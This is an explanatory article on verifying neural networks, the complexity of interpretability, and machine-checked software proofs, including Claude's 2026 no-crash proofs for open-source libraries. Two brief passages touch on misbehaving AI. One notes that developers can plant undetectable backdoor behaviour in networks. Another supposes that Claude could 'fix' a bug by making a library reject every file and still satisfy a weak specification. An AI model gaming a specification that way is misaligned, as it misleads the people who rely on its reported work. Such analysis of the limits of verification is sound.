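The bound on B uses a slope of ¼, but any slope from 0 to 1 would give a valid bound. Tools adjust such slopes automatically to get the tightest result, though here no other slope improves on the result of 0.75.

The verifier therefore branches on unit A. If A is off, x is at most 0, so B is off too and y = 0. If A is on, it outputs exactly x. With a slope of ½ in the bound on B,

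y ≤ x − (x − ½) = 0.5.

Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is finished. Two units have four on-off patterns, but the verifier needed only two cases because it never had to split on B. In a larger network, it would keep splitting the cases that remain unproved. If it had to split on every unit, each case would be linear and could be analysed exactly, so the method is complete in principle.

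### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare such tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track, about networks that range from roughly 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds each, many of them in about two seconds. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108 questions.

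The table shows how the winner did on some of the sets of questions.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Stability | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 36 of 45 |
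| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some questions about VGG-16, the largest network, allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed on or off. For the traffic-sign classifiers, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property. Another set of questions came from a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more units that can switch. This makes the same property harder to prove, so difficulty also depends on how the network represents the function.

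The 94 per cent figure depends on the choice of questions. Nearly a third concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner settled all of those. Without them, its share is 91 per cent. On the other hand, the people who proposed the CIFAR-100 questions deliberately left out images for which a simple method already finds a proof.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. The competition's rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Ladner and colleagues would like future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

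### Few inputs, noisy weights and rounded numbers

Three papers from 2026 examine whether some realistic restriction would make even the worst cases easy to verify.

ACAS Xu has only five inputs. A network with d inputs and one layer of n units has at most roughly nᵈ on-off patterns, so for any fixed d one can check them all in polynomial time. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in d. Most theorists therefore believe that no algorithm can decide this in a time where the power of n stays fixed as d grows, such as 2ᵈ × n³ steps. Approximating the network's maximum output to within a constant factor is also W[1]-hard in d.

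Froese and colleagues also concluded that checking every pattern is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. OpenAI has since disproved that hypothesis, so this conclusion is no longer supported. The W[1]-hardness result is unaffected because it relies on a weaker assumption, and the disproof doesn't by itself provide a faster way to verify networks.

Small random changes to the numbers in a hard problem can make it easy. For example, the simplex algorithm is slow on some specially built problems, but these depend on exact numerical coincidences that such changes remove. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that hard networks don't all depend on such coincidences. If every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048, no verifier that is always right can have a polynomial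 average running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most theorists doubt.

The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every setting of the variables. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian builds a network with four ReLU units per clause, whose maximum output is exactly a third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. For a formula with 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if it isn't. The noise shifts the output by less than 6 on average, so it almost never moves the maximum across the midpoint of 190. The gap and the shift both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the same noise level works for formulas of every size. Soltanalian does not claim that typical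 trained networks are hard to verify.

Networks on real hardware store numbers in a limited number of bits, so they have only finitely many possible inputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification with linear inequalities is still NP-complete for such quantised networks. The clause construction still works because it needs only weights such as 1 and ½, which almost any number format can represent exactly.

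*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved a problem of this kind PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues trace the extra difficulty to two features of that problem, whereas some people had attributed it to quantisation itself. The problem's specifications can refer to individual bits, and the number of bits is given as a separate number. A question can therefore specify million-bit numbers by including only "1000000", so the network's input may be exponentially longer than the question. If the network's weights are already stored at the width in question, the problem is NP-complete even with bit-level specifications. By this measure, verifying the network that runs is no harder than verifying an idealised version with exact numbers.

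### What a proof leaves open

Most verifiers still model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on machines that add numbers in different orders. Alsmann and colleagues cite 2021 work by Jia and Rinard showing that the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic can invalidate a verifier's guarantees.

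The verifier's own calculations also introduce rounding errors. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in Reluplex but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Some newer tools handle rounding better. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is designed to account for it when running on an ordinary processor.

A proof also assumes that the deployed network has exactly the weights that were verified. A hardware fault can flip a bit in memory, and in analogue chips every weight may be slightly off at once. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) argues that current complete verifiers can't handle the analogue case, because their encodings treat weights as constants.

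Many verified properties cover only tiny neighbourhoods of particular inputs. For the vision transformers in the competition, each question concerns one image, in which every pixel value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another set of questions concerns indoor scenes seen by a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for one image does not carry over to the next. Some proofs cover every state of a system, but only for small systems. The competition included 12 such questions about controllers with two to six state variables, and the winner settled them all.

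The head-on property of ACAS Xu covers a wider range of inputs than these, but it is narrow too. At the stated speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second. The strongest advice is to turn at 3 degrees per second, which would hardly change their paths in that time. None of the ten properties covers whether aircraft that follow the advice will avoid each other. Proving that they will would require analysing a series of decisions and the aircraft's motion between them, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. Certifying an aircraft requires further evidence beyond such a proof.

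For most tasks, nobody can write the specification. The rules for ACAS Xu were comparatively easy to state because its five inputs are physical quantities and the lookup table provided answers to compare with. But nobody knows how to write inequalities about pixel values that hold for all the images that show a pedestrian and no others. Sälzer and Lange note that linear specifications can hardly express meaningful properties of such complex data. A specification can instead require the label to stay the same near known images, but then it doesn't cover images unlike them.

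### Language models and training for verifiability

Large language models today have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Most are transformers, and the vision transformers in the table are much smaller than VGG-16, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify, but the winning tool still left 77 of the 200 questions unanswered. A language model also runs once for every word or word fragment it produces, so a proof about a whole reply would have to cover many consecutive runs.

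The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much of a language system can currently be verified. A language model represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer sorts these lists into two classes. One of the classifiers is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers the classifier for a box of such lists but not the language model that produces them, so a rephrased question may produce a list outside the box.

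Developers can respond to these difficulties by training networks to be verifiable. In certified training, a program calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all inputs near each training image, and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong label. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight.

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0 per cent of all images, the label was correct and the verifier proved that it would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and the verifier proved 35.5 per cent of all images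 robust to changes of that size. Ordinary training gives well over 90 per cent accuracy on these photographs, so training a network to be verifiable makes it much less accurate.

Verification can still take a long time after certified training. Of the 60,000 questions across the six networks, 2,994 were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the 83.5 per cent network was slightly more accurate, but the share of questions that timed out rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. Certified training also needs a specification from the start, so it can help only when someone can write one for the task.

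## Finding the parts of a network that explain its behaviour

Verifying a network requires a specification, but someone who can't write one may still want to know why the network made a particular decision. Three versions of that question are precise enough to study mathematically. What is the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision? What is the smallest set of input values that fixes the decision, whatever the other inputs are? What is the smallest part of the network that makes the same decision on its own? Researchers call such a part a "circuit", but "subnetwork" avoids confusion with logic circuits.

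### A network with three hidden units

Suppose an alarm has three on-off sensors, x, y and z, and a network with three ReLU units:

A = max(0, x + y − 1), B = max(0, x + z − 1), C = max(0, y + z − 1).

Each unit outputs 1 if both its sensors are on and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds if A + B + C is at least 1, so it sounds whenever at least two sensors are on.

Now suppose all three sensors are on. Switching off one leaves the alarm sounding, so the smallest change that silences it is to switch off two. The smallest set of inputs that fixes the decision also has two members. For example, if x and y are on, the alarm sounds whether or not z is on, but x alone is not enough.

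To test a subnetwork, we can set the outputs of all the other units to 0. With all three sensors on, any single unit is enough to trigger the alarm. But unit A alone does not trigger it when only x and z are on, or only y and z. Its output matches the full network's on six of the eight possible inputs, and only the complete set of three units matches on all eight. So a subnetwork that reproduces one decision may not reproduce others.

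This network has only eight possible inputs and eight sets of hidden units, so a computer can check them all. With 300 sensors and 300 hidden units, there would be 2³⁰⁰ of each.

### Decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tests the common claim that simple models are easier to interpret than neural networks. It compares how hard it is to answer such questions about three kinds of model with on-off inputs: decision diagrams, perceptrons, and neural networks (MLPs with ReLU units). A decision diagram is a flowchart that checks one input at a time and never checks the same input twice on one route. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold.

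| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs fix the decision? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs fix the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

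Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in a single step. Most theorists believe it is larger than NP. For neural networks, the second question is in Σ₂ᵖ because it combines two searches, one for a set of inputs and one for a setting of the other inputs that would change the decision.

The first two questions are easy for perceptrons because each input always contributes the same amount to the total. An algorithm can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and then test the top k. No such ranking exists for neural networks in general. In the alarm network, switching x off makes no difference if y and z are both on, but silences the alarm if only one of them is on.

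The counting problem is in the same complexity class for perceptrons and neural networks. But an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy for perceptrons, while under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for neural networks.

These classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification that treats k as a small fixed number, Barceló and colleagues showed that the first question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result depends on an unproven assumption about the classes involved, and it doesn't separate closer depths, such as 6 and 12 layers.

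### Which searches for subnetworks are tractable

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) similarly analyses subnetworks of MLPs. Deciding whether some subnetwork of at most a given number of neurons reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-complete. If the subnetwork has to match on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An efficient translation turns the one-input problem into a logical formula that a satisfiability solver may be able to handle, but no such translation exists for the all-inputs problem unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP.

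Deciding whether removing at most u neurons can change a network's output on a given input is NP-complete. The corresponding problem for patching is also NP-complete. In patching, researchers copy the activity of some neurons from a run on one input into runs on other inputs, to see whether those runs then produce the first run's output. Finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient subnetwork is NP-hard, and counting the sufficient subnetworks is #P-complete.

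Finding a subnetwork that explains a network's behaviour can be hard even when the subnetwork is small. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons, and the number of such sets grows roughly as the tenth power of the network's size. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search is W[1]-hard, even if the network's depth, its weights and its numbers of inputs and outputs all stay small. The exponent in the search time therefore probably has to grow with the size of the subnetwork.

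Finding an approximately smallest sufficient subnetwork is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest in percentage terms as one likes. This is true even of randomised algorithms that are allowed to be wrong occasionally.

Some less ambitious questions are tractable:

- Which neurons respond strongly to every input in one collection and to none in another? An algorithm can run the network on all these inputs and read off the answer.
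- Does the output on a given input survive the removal of any k neurons from a small set of suspects? For 20 suspects, at most about a million runs settle this.
- Which subnetwork reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without? Adolfi and colleagues call such a subnetwork quasi-minimal.

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal subnetwork quickly. The algorithm lists the neurons in some order and looks for a point where removing all the neurons before it preserves the output, but removing the next one as well does not. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs. However, if the first neuron in the list is indispensable, the algorithm returns the whole network, which is a correct answer but explains almost nothing.

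Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why subnetworks found in practice are often disappointing. For example, a 2023 program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues tests components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't reliably solve the hard versions of the problem unless P = NP. It is better suited to finding quasi-minimal subnetworks, which may contain many unnecessary neurons and may fail on inputs that nobody tested.

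### Subnetworks with a proof attached

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can extend the guarantee that a reduced network behaves like the original from a few tested inputs to all the inputs near them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start with a whole network and try removing one component at a time by setting its output to 0. They combine the original and reduced networks into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that their scores for the correct class never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, for three images and every small change to their pixels. They leave the component out only if the proof succeeds.

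They compared this with a version that tests only the three images themselves. Three of their four networks classify images, and the fourth predicts a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The components are neurons in the handwritten-digit network and filters in the other three. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image.

| Task | Components | Kept after testing | Tested subnetworks that also held nearby | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
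|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The component counts and times are averages over at least 100 sets of images. Testing took less than a second, but most of the resulting subnetworks broke the tolerance somewhere close to the images. Adding one to three components on average prevented this.

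The subnetworks are small partly because the guarantee is narrow. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes five times as large in images of handwritten digits, the average subnetwork grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8 of the network's 31, which is hardly a simplification. The guarantee also covers only the correct class's score, so another class could still score higher. When the correct class had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, the average subnetwork had 12.0 neurons.

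Removing components one at a time can also stop before reaching the smallest set that reproduces the network's output. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six components. One component computes y, two compute x, two compute whether exactly one of x and y is 1, and one always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, so its output always equals y. The y component and the two x components are enough to reproduce this output, and removing any one of them makes it wrong for some inputs. But removing both x components at once leaves the y component, which is enough by itself.

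This can't happen if adding components to a working subnetwork never stops it working, and Hadad and colleagues describe a stricter guarantee that has this property. The guarantee also lets them prove that a subnetwork is the smallest possible. If removing a set of components breaks the full network, every working subnetwork must include at least one member of that set. A solver can calculate the fewest components needed to include at least one member of every such set found so far, and no working subnetwork can be smaller. In some runs on handwritten digits, the subnetwork found by removing components one at a time was this size.

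### How an explanation can shorten a proof

A proof about every possible input can be much shorter if it uses an explanation of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, and on average these were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

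Each network has one attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, and the head copies the numbers roughly in proportion to their weights. For the input 5, 17, 18, 20, the number 20 gets about 90 per cent of the weight, so the network outputs 20.

Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof relies on the head taking a weighted average. For each choice of largest number and last number, it checks only inputs in which any remaining positions hold copies of these or of one other number. If the network is right for all the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also right when the remaining positions hold a mixture of numbers. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times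 fewer. The minimum accuracy it guarantees averages 95.3 per cent across the 151 networks.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using the fact that the head gives more weight to larger numbers. Numbers well below the maximum get so little weight that the proof can group them and use the worst case for what the head copies from them. The shorter proof takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent. Further simplifications reduced the guarantee to 28 per cent, and in some cases to almost nothing.

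Better understanding therefore made the proofs shorter, but each simplification ignored details of the network and weakened the guarantee. The guarantee weakened less when the explanation was more accurate. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks in which attention came closer to depending only on the size of the number.

Small errors were the main obstacle. The rule for attention is a product of several tables of weights, and replacing each table with a much simpler one introduces a small error. In the real network these errors mostly don't build up, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way unless it can rule that out. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't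 build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which is also the aim of ARC, the organisation that funded their work.

Sampling is still a better way to measure accuracy than a proof, unless certainty is needed. Testing ten thousand random inputs would give the accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Single neurons may be easier to read than expected

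Explaining a large language model requires breaking it into meaningful parts. Many researchers had concluded that single neurons were poor candidates because each seemed to respond to unrelated things, so they turned to sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that re-express a model's activity using a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers describe its activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used this to trace subnetworks of ordinary neurons.

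In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that most neurons have one main job. One neuron in an image-recognition network had become a standard example of confusion because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata found that cats' faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped outline, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces.

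In his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

The improvement over earlier work is hard to measure. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, if the judgements are right. But thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 1.7 per cent directly with a 90 per cent figure from a different model.

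Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still seem to mix concepts. Nanda also doubts that labelling neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning may contribute to something dangerous when active with others. If 2 to 4 per cent of poles stay unexplained, that is 20,000 to 40,000 in a model with a million poles.

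A network can be hard to analyse even when its neurons have clear meanings. In the networks that Katz and colleagues built from logical formulas, each ReLU unit that represents a clause has one exact meaning for on-off inputs, which is that the clause is false. Deciding whether some input satisfies all the clauses at once is still NP-complete.

### Why hard questions don't make networks incomprehensible

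Finding the smallest explanation of a decision can be hard even when a good explanation is easy to find. Even for decision trees, it is NP-complete to decide whether some k inputs fix a decision. Yet people can follow a tree of moderate size from top to bottom, and the inputs checked along the way always fix the decision, though a smaller set may do so too. The hardness results above therefore don't imply that nobody can understand neural networks.

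The hardness proofs also rely on networks built to encode difficult problems, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Solvers often handle industrial formulas easily even though satisfiability is NP-complete, and α,β-CROWN settled most of the questions in the 2026 verification competition. But the competition's networks were small by current standards, and researchers have much less evidence about the search for subnetworks. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for structure in trained weights that separates easy cases from hard ones, but they did not look for it.

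Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on its purpose. Knowing one neuron that a behaviour depends on may be enough to switch the behaviour off for a given input. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy may satisfy someone choosing between two networks. But it allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a safety inspector would want to know which inputs those are. Some explanations, such as those ARC is seeking, may be useful to an algorithm even if people cannot understand them.

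Trained networks are least likely to be easy to analyse when a developer wants to hide something in them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some kinds of behaviour in a network that no efficient inspection can find.

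## Proved software: the seL4 kernel, the CompCert compiler and proofs written by AI

An engineer who wants to prove a system correct can design it to be easy to analyse. Rice's theorem rules out a general test of correctness, but the engineer needs a proof for only one program, and can rewrite that program if the proof fails. Wolfram's remark that a proof may take unlimited effort applies best to programs that nobody designed, because people who write a program usually have a reason to think it works, and a proof can start from that reason.

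### An invariant for a short loop

The usual way to prove something about a loop is to find an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. The following program divides a whole number a by a positive whole number b, using only addition and subtraction.

1. Set q to 0 and r to a.
2. As long as r is at least b, subtract b from r and add 1 to q.
3. Return q and r.

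For a = 17 and b = 5, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), then (2, 7), then (3, 2), so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2.

The invariant is that a = q × b + r and r is not negative. It is true at the start, when q is 0 and r is a. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because

(q + 1) × b + (r − b) = q × b + r,

and because the program subtracts b only when r is at least b. When the loop ends, r is also less than b, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. The loop must end, because every pass lowers r by at least 1 and r never drops below 0. This proof covers every a and every positive b. If b were 0, the loop would run forever, so the specification has to exclude that case.

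No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop, so people often have to supply one. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a solver to check most of the steps automatically. But Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that users must often add invariants and quantities that decrease with each pass, and that this requires knowledge of logic that most developers lack.

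The specification can also be too weak. Suppose it required only that a = q × b + r. A program that always returned q = 0 and r = a would meet it without dividing anything, and a proof checker would accept a proof that the program met the specification.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known piece of proved software is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification requires. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof has 200,000 lines.

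The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first defines what each request to the kernel should do, but not how. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that the second description allows everything the C code can do, and that the first allows everything the second allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows an invalid pointer, whatever requests a faulty or malicious program sends it.

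Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants. For example, the kernel keeps queues in which each item points to the next one and the one before, and one invariant is that these links match. Adding an item briefly breaks this invariant because the kernel has to change the links one at a time. Klein and colleagues had to show that the code that adds an item always restores the links and that no other part of the kernel can damage them.

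seL4's developers designed the kernel to keep such proofs manageable. It runs on one processor and mostly ignores interruptions from devices while it is working, so few things can happen halfway through an operation. It leaves device drivers and decisions about sharing out memory to programs outside the kernel. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes to the two descriptions. Roughly half corrected mistakes, and the rest made the proof easier.

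### Twenty person-years

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, a rate of roughly two lines of C per person per working day. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and general groundwork, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only six.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

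Changing proved code can also take a lot of work. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. But another new feature, which changed less than 5 per cent of the code, broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C were verified. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the kernel's binary code matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which programs may access what.

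### Testing a proved compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce mistakes into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Its proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

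Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared CompCert with ten other compilers. They wrote a program, Csmith, that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the others was probably wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

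Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

Yang and colleagues at first found bugs in CompCert too, including six that made it produce wrong code. All six were in an early stage of translation that the proof didn't cover. Two other bugs came from a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the instruction can't hold a number below −32,768. The description left out this limit on the assumption that the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers, which it did.

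CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the early stage. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no wrong code. A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it faster. They had found bugs in these stages in every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert, whose proof covers these stages.

This is strong evidence that the proof works, partly because the same method had found so many bugs elsewhere. But Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings, fractional numbers or recursion, so the tests don't cover those.

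### Sixteen bugs at the edges of three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of the same data on several servers, which is hard to do correctly because messages get lost and servers fail. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and testing. They looked in particular for bugs in the protocols that keep the copies consistent and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many such bugs.

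Eleven of the bugs involved the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server crashed when a request arrived in more than one piece. It also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, the code that crashed was in the proved part. It used up a limited area of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

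Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could have led a tool to approve incorrect programs. The remaining two bugs were in specifications. In one test program, the check for inconsistent data could never fail, because it tested a condition that the program had already established. The other specification bug was in IronFleet, a system developed at Microsoft whose servers recognise repeated requests, so that a payment, say, doesn't go through twice if the network delivers the message twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this function by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification didn't cover repeated requests, though someone who relied on the word "verified" might not have known.

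The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes them a good target for testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks

AI has since greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that language models suit this work despite their mistakes because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody has to trust the model or read its proofs. An early account, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that the AI model Claude could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to act as its project manager.

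In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI systems that can easily find and exploit bugs. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, meaning it feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes.

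A fuzz test already contains a simple specification, which is that the program should finish normally on every input. The project turned this into a statement about the compiled program and had Claude prove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a test calls a library. For any input under 64 MB, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. The work took a few weeks.

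Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as the whole seL4 proof. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. It also checked the Busy Beaver proof.

The attempts to prove the libraries safe also revealed hundreds of bugs that tests had missed for years, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. In another, a counter could drop below zero during decompression, causing the program to write outside its memory area. Claude fixed such bugs and then proved the corrected versions.

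### What the 239 proofs leave out

The guarantee is much narrower than seL4's. A decompression library that always returned the wrong file would meet the specification, as long as it finished normally. So would one in which Claude had dealt with a bug by making the library reject every file. The proofs also don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, or parts of a library that the tests never call.

The proofs apply to programs that run as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, under a formal model of the Linux operating system. Because they are about compiled code, nobody needs to trust the compiler. But most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, and compiling the same library for one of those produces a different program, which the proofs don't cover.

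People have to check whether the model of Linux is right and whether each specification matches its fuzz test, because Rocq can't. Anthropic has published some of these trusted components and invited others to examine them. It also published specifications for cases that Claude could not prove, so the 239 successes came from a larger number of attempts.

### Writing down what the program should do

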